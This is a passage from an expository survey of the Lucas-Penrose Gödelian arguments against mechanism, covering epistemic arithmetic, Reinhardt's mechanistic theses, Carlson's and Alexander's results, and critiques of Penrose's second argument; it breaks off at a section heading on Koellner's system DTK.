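Lucas and Penrose also draw different conclusions. Lucas wanted to free ethics from the picture of people as automata. Penrose concludes that physics must contain some process that no computer can simulate, and looks for it in quantum mechanics. He considers whether natural selection could have given people a suitable algorithm, but dismisses the idea, arguing that the slightest mutation would tend to make an algorithm useless. Krajewski points out that this makes such an algorithm improbable, whereas the argument from Gödel's theorem was supposed to show that it is impossible.

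### Machines that revise their output

Lucas defines a machine strictly, as something with a fixed number of kinds of operation and of initial assumptions, so that anyone with enough time and paper could write out its run as a proof in a formal system. It may choose steps at random, but only from permissible ones. Turing had suggested that machines above some critical level of complexity might behave quite differently from simple ones. Lucas allows this, but says that if such a device answered the Gödel question correctly, its builders would have created a mind and it would no longer count as a machine. Krajewski objects that this makes the dispute partly one about the word "machine". To avoid this, he uses the word for anything that works by steps equivalent to those Turing described.

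The second premise has caused less trouble. The philosopher Daniel Dennett complained that people do not sit around uttering theorems. They joke, nod, make slips of the tongue and talk nonsense. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect first given as a talk in 1990, Lucas (2003) replied that a model of a person has to include that person's arithmetic, whatever else it includes, so a machine that cannot pass a school mathematics exam does not represent a graduate.

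The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that goes beyond deduction. It might adopt as an axiom a conjecture it had neither proved nor refuted, and drop it if a contradiction turned up. An example is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Lucas answered that if the machine adopts and drops axioms by definite rules, Gödel's method applies to those rules too.

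That answer is wrong as it stands. Gödel's theorem applies to sets of sentences that a program can list, and the sentences a self-correcting machine finally settles on need not form such a set. For example, a machine could go through all the Π1 sentences, accept each one provisionally, and withdraw it on finding a counterexample. In the long run it would keep exactly the true Π1 sentences. These include Con(F) for every consistent F, and no program can list them. Nobody could use the machine as a source of proofs, because it never indicates which of the sentences it currently accepts are final. But it is an ordinary Turing machine, and it ends up accepting the Gödel sentence of every consistent formal system. Putnam made the general point in 1995 that Gödel's theorem does not apply to programs that can revise their conclusions about what they have proved.

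Lucas could correctly reply that every such machine still misses some more complicated truths. But the mind could identify one of them by Gödel's method only if it knew that the machine's final answers were true.

### Are people consistent?

An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, so Lucas's contest cannot distinguish a mind from an inconsistent machine. Turing had noted that people often get things wrong too. Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people are machines, but inconsistent ones.

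Lucas replied that human inconsistencies "are mistakes rather than set policies". People who notice they have contradicted themselves withdraw one of the statements. They are also selective about what they will say, whereas an inconsistent system proves 2 + 2 = 5 as readily as 2 + 2 = 4.

Selectivity is weak evidence of consistency, though. The theorems of a system include everything that follows from its axioms, however long the derivation. If the shortest route to a contradiction takes a billion steps, someone who reasons from those axioms may seem selective all their life. Gottlob Frege did not notice that his own system of logic was inconsistent. Krajewski points out that when contradictions appeared in set theory more than a century ago, mathematicians carried on with ordinary mathematics without difficulty, much as a large program with bugs can work well in normal use. The Internet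 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* mentions another possibility, that people reason by a logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything.

Lucas considered machines that contain a contradiction without acting on it. One of them, on proving both P and ¬P, rejects whichever has the longer proof. He called this special pleading, because the machine uses a rule of inference when the result is convenient and abandons it otherwise. That is a fair criticism of a reasoner, but mechanism is a claim about how people actually think, and people may well think in ways that deserve criticism.

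In the 1990 talk Lucas conceded that against a sufficiently well hidden inconsistency, "the Gödelian argument can avail us nothing". He argued instead that if all minds are ultimately inconsistent, no reasons are worth anything, including the mechanist's reasons for mechanism, so the mechanist has no rational case. Krajewski is sympathetic, and finds it very implausible that human thought is hopelessly inconsistent. Elsewhere Lucas suggested that we must assume our own consistency in order to think at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we might have to assume it and still be inconsistent.

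Lucas's appeal to self-correction also weakens his first premise. If people hold contradictory beliefs until they notice and repair them, the consistent set K can only be what remains after all the repairs. To compare people and machines fairly, we must then consider a machine that also repairs its output, and the sentences it finally keeps may not be the theorems of any F.

### Who vouches for the machine?

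Putnam's main objection is that even if the mind and the machine are both consistent, the mind has no way to know that G is true. Gödel's proof shows that if F is consistent then G is true, but F proves this conditional too. Lucas states the objection as the difference between "I can see that, if F is consistent, G is true" and "If F is consistent, I can see that G is true." Only the second claim would distinguish the mind from the machine, and Gödel's proof supports only the first.

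Lucas answers that the mechanist supplies the missing premise, because anyone who seriously proposes a machine as a model of a mind should be willing to say whether it is consistent. He compares this to the two public examinations that Oxford students sat. If the mechanist cannot vouch for the machine's consistency, it fails the first examination and nobody need take it seriously. If the mechanist does vouch for it, the machine fails the second, because the mind now knows that G is true and the machine cannot prove G. It would also be enough to ask whether the machine can prove its own Gödel sentence. If it can, it is inconsistent. If it can't, it is consistent, because an inconsistent machine would prove every sentence, and so G is true.

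This makes the contest unfair, because the mind asserts G using information that the machine never received. Given the same information, a machine could add Con(F) to its axioms and derive G in a few lines. Lucas would say that this is now a different machine. But if new information turns one machine into another, then a mind that learns Con(F) from the mechanist has changed in the same way, and what it can produce afterwards doesn't show what it could produce before. In 1979 the American philosopher David Lewis drew this distinction between what Lucas will assert when nobody accuses him of being a particular machine and what he will assert once somebody does. The machine's output may also depend on what it has been told, so it can be compared with Lucas's only in similar circumstances.

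The mechanist may also be unable to answer. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* gives the example of the system PA + RH, where RH is the Riemann hypothesis. This is a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, and it has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. A result of the logician Georg Kreisel shows that RH can be written as a Π1 sentence. If RH is false, there is a counterexample and PA can prove that it is one, so PA + RH is inconsistent. If RH is true, all the axioms of PA + RH are true, so the system is consistent. PA + RH is therefore consistent exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true.

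When Koellner published this in 2018, nobody knew whether the Riemann hypothesis (RH) was true, so nobody knew whether PA + RH was consistent. Studying Gödel's proof would not have helped. A proof of RH would establish that PA + RH is consistent, but it would come from work on the hypothesis itself, not from an insight into the system's consistency.

The reasoning works for any Π1 sentence P, since PA + P is consistent exactly when P is true. A mind that could tell whether each formal system is consistent could therefore settle every Π1 sentence. It could then tell whether each program runs forever, which Turing proved no machine can do. Anyone who starts the argument by assuming that the mind has this power has already assumed that the mind is not a machine.

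Lucas denies that he needs a method that always works, since we may still be able to tell in particular cases whether a machine is consistent. For PA, there is a convincing consistency proof by the German logician Gerhard Gentzen, which uses a principle that PA itself cannot justify. Lucas says that a mechanist who doesn't know whether the machine is consistent should go and find out. But a machine can have the same output as a mind even if nobody can certify that it is consistent. The first examination excludes such machines, and if the mind is a machine, it may be one of them.

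### Extra axioms and a sentence about Lucas

Ten years earlier, Lewis (1969) had raised a different difficulty, about how Lucas obtains his additional theorems. *Lucas against Mechanism* described a system called Lucas arithmetic, which is PA plus a rule for inferring, from all the sentences that a given machine can produce, the sentence expressing that the machine's output is consistent. The rule never leads from truths to a falsehood, because true sentences cannot contradict one another. Lewis therefore granted that Lucas is entitled to go beyond PA.

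But to apply the rule, Lucas has to know that certain sentences are the machine's whole output, and no mechanical method can establish this in general. Suppose a machine prints 0 = 0, then runs some program, and prints 1 = 1 if the program halts. Its whole output is 0 = 0 exactly when the program never halts, so a general mechanical method for checking outputs would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. In *Lucas Against Mechanism*, Lewis concludes that we do not know how much of this arithmetic Lucas can produce, and that he could go beyond PA and still be a machine. Lucas later replied that minds, unlike machines, can reason by Lewis's rule. But this reply assumes that minds have such an ability, which the argument was supposed to prove.

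Whiteley (1962), in *Minds, Machines and Godel*, thought Lucas's argument looked like a "logical conjuring-trick". He replied with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he is saying that he cannot consistently do so. If he is consistent, he cannot assert it, so the sentence is true, and everyone else can assert it without difficulty.

Lucas generally answers critics who point to the mind's limits by saying that he never claimed the mind was superior to machines in every respect, only that it was different from each of them. Whiteley's sentence does not refute this, because it isn't a sentence of arithmetic and shows at most that Lucas differs from other people. But it does show that a person can be unable to assert a truth that is obvious to everyone else. If Lucas were a consistent machine, his own Gödel sentence would be another such truth, and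 his difficulty with it would not feel to him like a mechanical limitation.

### Answering every machine

Lucas is confident that he can answer whatever machine the mechanist proposes. The statistician I. J. Good and the philosopher Judson Webb asked where this confidence comes from. If it comes from Gödel's recipe for constructing G, a machine can follow the recipe too. If it comes from something else, Lucas has not shown that he will always succeed. Lucas replied that each single refutation follows a recipe, but that the general claim rests on having "got the hang" of the method, just as someone who has seen an argument work for one number after another can see that it works for all of them. The comparison fails because the method does not work for inconsistent machines, whose Gödel sentences are false.

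Krajewski turned this weakness into a theorem. Number all the Turing machines, and suppose someone has a fixed procedure for replying to them that meets three conditions:

- A program could carry out the procedure.
- It gives a reply to every consistent machine, and perhaps to some others.
- Its reply to a consistent machine is an arithmetical sentence which that machine never produces.

Krajewski proves that the replies, taken together, are inconsistent. Let A be the set of all the replies, and suppose that A is consistent. A program can carry out the procedure and therefore list A, so some machine, number k, produces exactly the sentences in A. Machine k is then consistent, so the procedure has a reply to it that machine k does not produce. This reply is therefore not in A, which contradicts the definition of A as the set of all replies. So A is inconsistent.

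The proof does not use truth or Gödel sentences, so choosing the replies more cleverly won't help. The procedure must at some point reply to an inconsistent machine. If it replies with that machine's Gödel sentence, the reply is false, and we can refute it in PA by checking a proof. Someone who accepts PA and follows the procedure therefore accepts a contradiction.

Penrose might say that only sound machines are serious candidates, so the others need no reply. Krajewski's second theorem covers this case. It replaces "consistent" with "sound" in the conditions, and the same proof shows that at least one of the replies is false.

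The theorems do not show that the mind is a machine, and Krajewski does not claim that they do. Lucas can avoid them by rejecting the first condition and insisting that his replies follow no fixed program, but Krajewski answers that this assumes the non-mechanical ability Lucas set out to prove. Moreover, Lucas can reply only when the mechanist has correctly said that the machine is consistent. But no program can list all and only the consistent machines, so a mechanist who could tell exactly which machines are consistent would have an ability that no machine has.

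Lucas's argument does work against particular machines. A mechanist who proposes PA as a model of the mind will agree that PA is consistent, and a mind that can prove Con(PA) is not PA. This is an instance of Gödel's 1951 result that the idealised mind is not any system it can prove sound. To conclude that the mind is no machine at all, Lucas needs it to succeed against machines whose consistency nobody has established.

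Krajewski imagines a civilisation of robots on the Moon. After many generations, a robot called Luke appears, with exactly the same mathematical abilities as Lucas. Luke can follow Gödel's proof and say that if Lucas is consistent, Lucas's Gödel sentence is true. Luke would be tempted to play the game against Lucas and would expect to win. If Luke then reasoned as Lucas did in 1961, it would conclude that it was not a machine.

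## Whether a mind could be a machine and know it

Lucas's argument fails if the mind cannot tell whether the machine is consistent. Benacerraf asked what Gödel's theorems would rule out if the mind did have such knowledge. *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (Benacerraf 2003, a reprint of a 1967 essay) reached a weaker conclusion than Lucas's: "if I am a Turing machine, then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one".

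Benacerraf starts from the set K of everything he can prove, together with whatever follows from it by logic. He can prove only truths, so K is consistent. He has just proved this, so the statement that K is consistent is itself in K. Now take a formal system F, specified by its program, and suppose three things:

- (a) He can prove that F contains basic arithmetic.
- (b) He can prove that every theorem of F is in K.
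- (c) Every member of K is a theorem of F.

Any part of a consistent set is consistent, so (b) lets him prove that F is consistent, and (a) lets him express this as Con(F). By (c), F then proves Con(F), so F is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. But every theorem of F is in K, so K is inconsistent, which is a contradiction.

So for every F, at least one of the three suppositions is false. Lucas thinks (c) is always false, which would mean that he can prove something that F cannot. But (c) may be true of some F while (a) or (b) is false. Benacerraf could then be a machine without being able to prove, from its program, that the machine does arithmetic and proves only what he can prove. He still couldn't prove this if someone handed him an exact copy of himself with the program on display. He concludes that a machine cannot obey Socrates' injunction to know thyself.

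Mechanism makes a substantial claim even if we don't know which machine we are, though Lucas replied that this ignorance "evacuates Mechanism of all content". If K = F for some unidentified F, Gödel's disjunction implies that some Π1 sentence is absolutely undecidable, which Gödel rejected. The ignorance may also be only partial, since someone who cannot prove that they are a certain machine may still have very good inductive evidence for it, as Shapiro (2006) points out in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*.

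Benacerraf had doubts about his own result. In an appendix, he derived a contradiction from the principles he had used for "what I can prove", without assuming he was a machine. Logicians therefore needed principles for K that they could show to be consistent.

### Axioms for the idealised mind

In the mid-1980s the logicians William Reinhardt and Stewart Shapiro developed epistemic arithmetic, or EA. It adds to the language of PA a symbol K that goes in front of a sentence, so that KP means "the idealised mind can prove P". K attaches to the sentence itself and not to its code number, which is how EA avoids Benacerraf's contradiction. There are four axioms for K, which hold for all P and Q:

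- **K1.** KP, whenever P is logically valid. The mind can prove every truth of logic.
- **K2.** K(P → Q) → (KP → KQ). If the mind can prove P, and can prove that P implies Q, it can prove Q.
- **K3.** KP → P. The mind proves only truths.
- **K4.** KP → KKP. If the mind can prove P, it can prove that it can.

EA also contains the axioms of PA, with induction extended to properties that involve K. For each of these axioms A, EA also contains KA, so the mind knows PA and the principles that govern its own knowledge. In particular, EA contains K(KP → P) for every P.

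Nobody has these abilities. K1 and K2 are the extreme idealisation that Gödel's argument already needed, K3 excludes mistakes, and K4 requires complete awareness of what one can prove. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* deliberately grants K all of them, because opponents of mechanism want to show that K exceeds every machine, and a more powerful K makes that easier. If even this K could match a machine, no argument against mechanism that assumes less about the mind will succeed.

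EA includes K(KP → P) for every P. This resembles the self-trust that Löb's theorem forbids, but Löb's proof does not carry over to EA as long as nothing in EA links K to a particular program. The proof needs the three derivability conditions and a sentence L equivalent to KL → P. K satisfies counterparts of the conditions, but the diagonal lemma supplies sentences like L only for properties of code numbers, and K is not one of those.

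Gödel's disjunction is about all sentences and about truth, so stating it requires a richer language than EA's. EAT adds a truth predicate to EA, along with Tarski's axioms for it, such as the axiom that "not P" is true exactly when P is not true. The predicate applies only to sentences that do not contain it.

Reinhardt proved the disjunction in EAT by following Gödel's informal argument, with the axioms supplying its premises. K3 and the truth axioms guarantee that any formal system matching K is sound, and the mind's knowledge of PA guarantees that the system contains enough arithmetic. EAT can also prove Gödel's second theorem. Anyone who accepts the axioms of EAT must therefore accept the disjunction, and to that extent Gödel was right to call it mathematically established.

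### Three versions of mechanism

All the formal systems can be numbered F₁, F₂, F₃ and so on. K = Fₑ means that the idealised mind can prove exactly the arithmetical sentences that Fₑ proves. Reinhardt distinguished three theses, in which ∃e means "there is a number e such that".

| Thesis | In symbols | In words | Together with EAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | ∃e (K = Fₑ) | Some machine matches the mind | Consistent |
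| Strong | K∃e (K = Fₑ) | The mind can prove that some machine matches it | Consistent |
| Super strong | ∃e K(K = Fₑ) | There is a particular machine that the mind can prove matches it | Inconsistent |

The weak thesis is simply mechanism. Its consistency with EAT means that no argument from these axioms can refute mechanism, however ingenious it is.

Alexander's *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) gives a short version of Reinhardt's refutation of the super strong thesis. Suppose the mind can prove that it is machine e. Then for each sentence P it can prove that KP holds if and only if machine e outputs P. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D that is equivalent in PA to "machine e does not output D".

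1. D ↔ machine e does not output D (the diagonal lemma)
2. KD ↔ machine e outputs D (the mind is machine e)
3. KD → D (K3)
4. D (if D were false, machine e would output D by line 1, so KD would hold by line 2, and D would be true by line 3)
5. KD (the mind can prove lines 1, 2 and 3, so by K1 and K2 it can prove line 4)
6. Machine e outputs D (lines 2 and 5)
7. Not D (lines 1 and 6)

Lines 4 and 7 contradict each other. The first four lines require only that the mind is machine e and that it proves nothing false, and both may well be true. Line 5 requires that the mind can *prove* both. If it can't, the argument stops at line 4, and D is a truth that the mind can't prove.

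Reinhardt also proved two related results in EA without identifying K with F. If the mind can prove, for each P, that P is true if F proves it, then there is a sentence that the mind can prove and can also prove is not in F. This is Gödel's second claim, and it holds even if no program can list F, as long as the language of EA can define F. In the other direction, suppose the mind can prove, for each P, that if it can prove P then so can F. Then it can also prove that it will never prove Con(F).

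The strong and super strong theses differ only in the order of K and ∃e. A flight attendant can know that one of the passengers is the oldest without knowing which one. In the same way, a mind might know that it is some machine without knowing which machine it is.

Koellner suspects that Lucas and Penrose missed this distinction. There is a good informal argument that the mind cannot prove, of any particular machine, that it is that machine. This does not imply that the mind is not a machine, or that it could never know that it is one, though it is easily mistaken for either claim. Lucas's game encourages the confusion because the mechanist has to name a machine and vouch for its consistency before play begins. The game therefore tests something close to the super strong thesis, while mechanism is only the weak one.

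### How a machine can know that it is a machine

We can show that a thesis is consistent with EA by describing a case in which the thesis and all of EA's axioms are true. For the weak thesis, the natural candidate is a machine that outputs exactly the theorems of EA. Saying that this machine "knows" P means only that it outputs P, so KP means "EA proves P". The difficulty is showing that K3 is true. On this reading, K3 means that everything EA proves is true, and we cannot show this by assuming that EA's axioms are true, because K3 is one of them.

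Shapiro found a way to avoid this circularity, and Alexander gives a streamlined version for a system much like EA. We can temporarily read KP as "EA proves P, and P is true". This definition is not circular, because P is shorter than KP, so we can settle the truth of short sentences first and work up to longer ones. K3 is now true by definition. K2 is true because, if P → Q and P are both provable and true, so is Q. The other axioms are just as easy to check. Since all the axioms of EA are true on this reading, so are all its theorems. This makes the words "and P is true" redundant, so KP is equivalent to "EA proves P", and our machine satisfies every axiom.

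This machine proves no arithmetical sentence that PA does not prove, because erasing every K from a proof in EA turns each axiom into either a logical truth or an axiom of PA. In particular, the machine doesn't prove Con(PA). But the proof doesn't depend on the machine being this weak. It would still work if we added all the arithmetical theorems of ZFC to EA, along with the axioms that the mind knows them, as long as those theorems are true.

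The strong thesis is much harder. The machine's axioms must now include the claim that some program lists what the machine knows, and the definition of KP as "provable and true" no longer helps. A program can list what is provable, but we can't assume that one can list what is both provable and true until we have shown that everything provable is true, which is what we were trying to show.

Reinhardt conjectured that the strong thesis is nevertheless consistent with EA, and the logician Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000 in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis*. The proof works with one property of numbers at a time. For each property the language can express, the machine knows that some program lists the numbers the machine can prove to have that property. Koellner also states the result for EAT.

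*Fast-collapsing theories* (Alexander, 2013) explains and simplifies Carlson's main idea, which is to put a date on every piece of knowledge. Each K in a sentence gets a later date than any K inside it. K4, for instance, becomes sentences such as "if the machine knows P at time 1, then at time 2 it knows that it knew P at time 1". What the machine knows at a given time follows from axioms that mention only earlier times. We can therefore show without circularity, one stage at a time, that everything it knows is true.

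The last step is to remove the dates. Carlson's dates are ordinals, which are numbers that continue the count after all the whole numbers. He shows that knowledge "collapses" at certain very late times, meaning that the machine knows exactly the same things about earlier matters at one of these times as at the next. From then on the dates make no difference, and erasing them leaves the original K. The argument requires ordinals somewhat larger than the one in Gentzen's consistency proof for PA. Alexander uses much smaller ones, but his version drops K4. K2 remains true of the machine in his version, but the machine no longer knows it in full.

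Carlson's machine knows K(KP → P) for every P, but it is still a formal system, so Löb's theorem applies to it. Suppose it is Fₑ, and let □ stand for provability in Fₑ. Then it proves □P → P only if it proves P. The machine accepts that whatever it can prove is true, but it cannot in general accept this about machine e, because it has no proof that it is machine e.

### What a machine gives up to know its own code

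Carlson's machine knows that it is sound but not which program it is. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2013) constructs a machine that knows its program but not that it is sound, a possibility Gödel had also allowed for.

For each number n, let Bₙ be a system containing the axioms of PA, K1, K2 and K4, and every sentence of the form "KP if and only if machine n outputs P". Bₙ also includes a technical axiom about logic and, for each of its axioms A, the axiom KA. It does not include K3. A program can list the theorems of Bₙ. A theorem of Stephen Kleene's, closely related to the diagonal lemma, shows that for some n, machine n outputs exactly the theorems of Bₙ. For that n, the axioms that identify the mind with machine n are correct.

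If we read KP as "Bₙ proves P", all the axioms of Bₙ are true, and so are all its theorems. K3 is therefore true of this machine, although the machine doesn't know it. Omitting K3 from the axioms removes the circle that Carlson had to work to avoid, and no ordinals are necessary. But the machine knows which program it is, so for this machine K is a property of code numbers, and by Löb's theorem it knows KP → P only for those P that it already knows.

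*Self-referential theories* (Alexander 2020) extends both constructions to infinitely many machines that know things about one another. The machines are ranked so that there is no infinite descending chain. In one arrangement, each machine knows every machine's code, including its own, but knows the soundness only of lower-ranked machines. In another, each machine knows that it and the lower-ranked machines are sound, but knows the exact codes only of the lower-ranked ones. It knows that the rest, including itself, have some code, but not which code. If the ranking has an infinite descending chain, neither arrangement is possible for machines that know some basic facts about ordinals.

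All these results identify K with the output of a machine that never retracts any of its output. Gödel's original theorems need not apply to a machine that corrects itself, but Savelyev (2022), in *Incompleteness for Stably Computable Formal Systems*, extends both theorems to the sets of sentences that such machines settle on. Let H be the set of arithmetical sentences that humanity asserts at some point and never later withdraws, and suppose that PA follows from H. In Savelyev's version of the disjunction, either no self-correcting machine settles on exactly H, or H proves a false Σ1 sentence, or H does not prove a certain arithmetical truth. A mechanist therefore cannot escape incompleteness merely by pointing out that people revise their opinions.

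### What the axioms leave open

EAT is consistent with mechanism, but this is no evidence that mechanism is true, because EAT is also consistent with mechanism being false. If KP just means "P is true", then K1 to K4 are trivially true, and so are the axioms that put K in front of other axioms. No program can list the truths of arithmetic, so on this reading no machine matches K and mechanism is false.

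It is also doubtful that K1 to K4 describe people. Koellner, who is sceptical of the whole debate, compares it to entering Kafka's castle, where everything proceeds rationally once we have accepted an implausible scenario. The refutation of the super strong thesis uses K1, K2 and K3. Actual people satisfy none of these, because they overlook consequences of what they know and some of their proofs are wrong. So the theorem does not prevent a real mathematician from learning exactly which program describes their own brain. They might never draw the conclusion D, or might draw it mistakenly.

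Stronger principles about K could still refute mechanism. EAT covers every assumption that Lucas and Penrose stated in their early arguments, so refuting mechanism would take a new assumption. Gödel expected it to come from a better understanding of concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (Koellner 2018) sets out a system, DTK, in which truth and absolute provability both apply to sentences about themselves, and shows that Gödel's disjunction is provable there too.

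## Penrose's second argument and the paradoxes of truth

Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) contains two arguments against mechanism. The first is a more careful version of Lucas's, and its conclusion is only that mathematicians do not use an algorithm they can know to be sound. The second appears near the end of the third chapter, partly as a dialogue with a robot mathematician. It is meant to refute mechanism itself, without requiring anyone to inspect a machine and judge whether it is consistent. The journal *Psyche* published nine commentaries on the book, and Penrose (1996) complained in reply that only the philosopher David Chalmers had addressed this second argument.

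### Supposing that I am F

Let "I am F" mean that F proves exactly what I can prove, so that K = F. Penrose supposes that he is F, without claiming to know it, and works out what follows. Let F⁺ be F with "I am F" added as an axiom, and let G⁺ be the Gödel sentence of F⁺.

1. If I am F, then F is sound, because I can prove only truths.
2. If I am F, then F⁺ is sound too, because its one extra axiom is true.
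3. If I am F, then G⁺ is true, because a sound system is consistent and the Gödel sentence of a consistent system is true.
4. If I am F, then F⁺ does not prove G⁺, by Gödel's theorem.
5. I have just proved the statement "if I am F, then G⁺". So if I am F, then F proves that statement.
6. If I am F, then F⁺ proves G⁺, because F⁺ contains F and has "I am F" as an axiom.
7. Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other, so I am not F.

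The argument uses no special facts about F, so it applies to every formal system.

The standard objection to Lucas is that F may be too complicated for anyone to tell whether it is consistent. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, raises the same objection to the first argument in *Shadows of the Mind*. Penrose had claimed that people could check F by examining its axioms and rules one at a time. But F might be a simulation of a whole brain, which does not come as a list of evident axioms. Craig's method would turn its output into axioms, but these could be as hard to judge as the brain itself. The second argument avoids this problem because nobody has to examine how F works. I start by believing that my own reasoning is sound, and if I suppose that I am F, I can conclude that F is sound too.

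The argument would also prove more than Benacerraf and Reinhardt did. They showed that the mind cannot prove that it is a given machine. Chalmers reads Penrose similarly, as supposing "I know that I am F", and points out that even this version would stop us from discovering empirically which system we are. Penrose answers that he needs only "I am F". Line 3 is a conditional, which I can prove without knowing whether I am F.

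A mechanist has to find a false premise or a faulty step. Replying that F could go through the same reasoning doesn't help, because that is already line 5 of the argument, and it leads to the contradiction.

### Chalmers's diagnosis

Chalmers rejects the premise that I know my own reasoning to be sound. BP stands for "the reasoner believes P", where B is a property of P's code number. Chalmers assumes that B meets the three derivability conditions in Löb's theorem, which here means that the reasoner is aware of its own beliefs and knows that it can apply modus ponens to them.

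If such a reasoner knows some arithmetic and establishes that it does not believe 0 = 1, by Löb's theorem it can establish 0 = 1. Chalmers derives the contradiction directly, from a sentence equivalent to "I do not believe this sentence". The derivation does not assume that a program could list the reasoner's beliefs. Chalmers concludes that Penrose blamed the wrong assumption: "Perhaps we are sound, but we cannot know unassailably that we are sound."

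Chalmers credits the idea to Daryl McCullough, another of the commentators. In *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, McCullough (1995) gives the example of ZFC with every true sentence of arithmetic added as an axiom. No program can list these axioms, but the language of set theory can define arithmetical truth, and therefore what this system proves. Gödel's reasoning then applies, so the system cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. A mind that surpassed every machine could therefore face the same limit.

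This is a problem for Penrose, who expects a future physics to explain the mind with non-computable processes. If such a physics gave a mathematical description of what an idealised person finds certain, we could use it to construct that person's Gödel sentence. A person who was certain of their own soundness would then reach a contradiction. McCullough infers that Penrose must either give up this certainty of soundness or accept that no mathematical theory can describe the mind.

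McCullough also gives an example without mathematics. Probes in a person's brain read their beliefs, and a light marked "no" flashes whenever they believe that the answer to a question is no. The experimenter asks, "Will the 'no' light flash?" If the person comes to believe that it won't, it flashes and the belief is false. So if all the person's beliefs are true, the light stays off. Onlookers can safely conclude this, but the person cannot, however hard they think. If they are certain that all their beliefs are true, they can work out that the answer is "no", and believing it makes them wrong.

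### Penrose's reply and the meaning of "sound"

Penrose finds Chalmers's conclusion too drastic. Mathematicians trust their methods of proof, and the purpose of a proof is to produce belief. Penrose thinks a reasoner can trust itself if we limit the kind of statement it may assert, and the argument in his book concerned only Π1 sentences.

Penrose imagines a system that asserts every true Π1 sentence and nothing else, which no machine could do. The system can believe, without asserting it, that all its assertions are true, and no contradiction follows. The sentence that would cause trouble is equivalent to "the system does not assert this sentence", but it isn't Π1, so the system never has to decide whether to assert it. For a machine, the corresponding sentence is the ordinary Gödel sentence, which is Π1. Penrose argues that when assertions are limited to Π1 sentences, the contradiction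 arises for machines but not for every reasoner that trusts itself.

However, the limit causes problems at two other steps. F⁺ proves a sentence P exactly when F proves "if I am F, then P". So to show at line 2 that F⁺ is sound, I need to know that these conditionals are true whenever F proves them. They are statements about me, not Π1 sentences, so it isn't enough to know that the Π1 sentences F proves are true. At line 5, "if I am F, then G⁺" is not a Π1 sentence either, so if F matches me only on Π1 sentences, my proving the conditional doesn't show that F proves it. *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, by the philosopher Johannes Stern, locates the failure at these two steps, even when the limit is relaxed to include all of arithmetic.

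Penrose suggests repeating the argument for more complicated classes of sentence, much as mathematicians reason about sets, then sets of sets, and so on. Each class would still need some limit, and the conditional about what I can prove at each level would again fall outside that level's class.

Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, had already complained that Penrose sometimes used "sound" to mean proving only true Π1 sentences, which is equivalent to being consistent, and sometimes to mean proving only truths of any kind. Feferman also found technical errors in the book. For instance, Penrose stated that if F is consistent, it stays consistent when we add either its Gödel sentence or its negation. A counterexample is S, which is PA together with the false axiom ¬Con(PA). Adding the Gödel sentence of S lets us prove Con(S), and therefore Con(PA), which contradicts the axiom.

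Penrose accepted the corrections. Feferman did not think the errors alone undermined Penrose's conclusions, and he too found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible. Working mathematicians reach proofs through insight and rules of thumb, not by generating every possible proof until the right one appears. But Feferman did not think Gödel's theorem gave any further reason to doubt the computational model.

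Feferman's more philosophical objection concerns how people come to know that a system is sound. Penrose answers that people understand what the axioms are about and see that the axioms are true. For set theory, this assumes that the axioms describe a definite world of sets, which Feferman says few philosophers of mathematics accept. Gödel himself said in a 1933 lecture that this kind of Platonism "cannot satisfy any critical mind". Feferman does not discuss the second argument in his review, an omission Penrose regretted, but the objection applies to it as well. Line 1 assumes that everything I can prove is true. If my proofs may use set theory, someone could believe that I will never contradict myself and still doubt that all my theorems are true.

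### Why the premises are inconsistent

Most logicians agreed that the second argument fails, but it took longer to establish why. Per Lindström argued in 2001 that it was inconclusive, and in 2006 he returned to the less settled question of exactly what was wrong with it. Shapiro had given an answer in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument* (2003). The argument seems to need notions of truth and provability that apply to all sentences without restriction, and with such notions its premises are inconsistent. The usual ways of restricting these notions either make the reasoning invalid or add assumptions that a mechanist can reject.

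Line 5 shows why Penrose needs unrestricted notions. In Reinhardt's theses, K = F means only that the mind and the machine prove the same arithmetical sentences. But "if I am F, then G⁺" is partly about what I can prove. To conclude that F proves it, Penrose needs F to match me on sentences about what I can prove, too. K must therefore be a property of code numbers that applies to sentences containing K. "True" must also apply to these sentences, since lines 1 and 2 are about whether everything F proves is true. I am also supposed to know that whatever I can prove is true. That sentence contains "true", so "true" must apply to sentences containing "true".

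Carlson's machine can consistently know that it is sound, because in epistemic arithmetic K is not a property of code numbers. Chalmers's conclusion therefore does not hold for every way of formalising self-knowledge, but it does hold for the kind of K that Penrose needs. The logicians John Myhill and Richard Montague showed that, for such a K, we cannot consistently assume both that the mind proves only truths and that it can prove whatever we prove about it.

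One way to rescue the argument is to treat truth as the source of the trouble. We say that everything in K is true, and then look for a consistent theory of truth. *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* works out what such a theory would have to include:

- If P, then "P" is true. Line 2 needs this to get from the supposition "I am F" to the truth of the new axiom.
- If "P" and "if P then Q" are true, so is "Q". Line 2 needs this because the theorems of F⁺ follow from its axioms through chains of inference.
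- If P is an arithmetical sentence, "P" is true exactly when P. Line 3 needs this to get from "G⁺ is true" to G⁺ itself.

These principles are inconsistent because of the liar sentence λ, which is equivalent to "λ is not true". Suppose ¬λ. Then λ is true, by the construction of λ, and ¬λ is true by the first principle. Since both would be true, "0 = 1" would be true by the first two principles, and by the third, 0 would equal 1. This is impossible, so λ holds. But then λ is true by the first principle, which contradicts its construction.

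This derivation does not use K. The premises contradict each other before we say anything about minds, so adding "I am F" to them also leads to a contradiction. Stern also shows that if we drop either the second or the third principle and keep the rest, including those about K, we can no longer prove that the mind is not a machine.

### Koellner's system DTK

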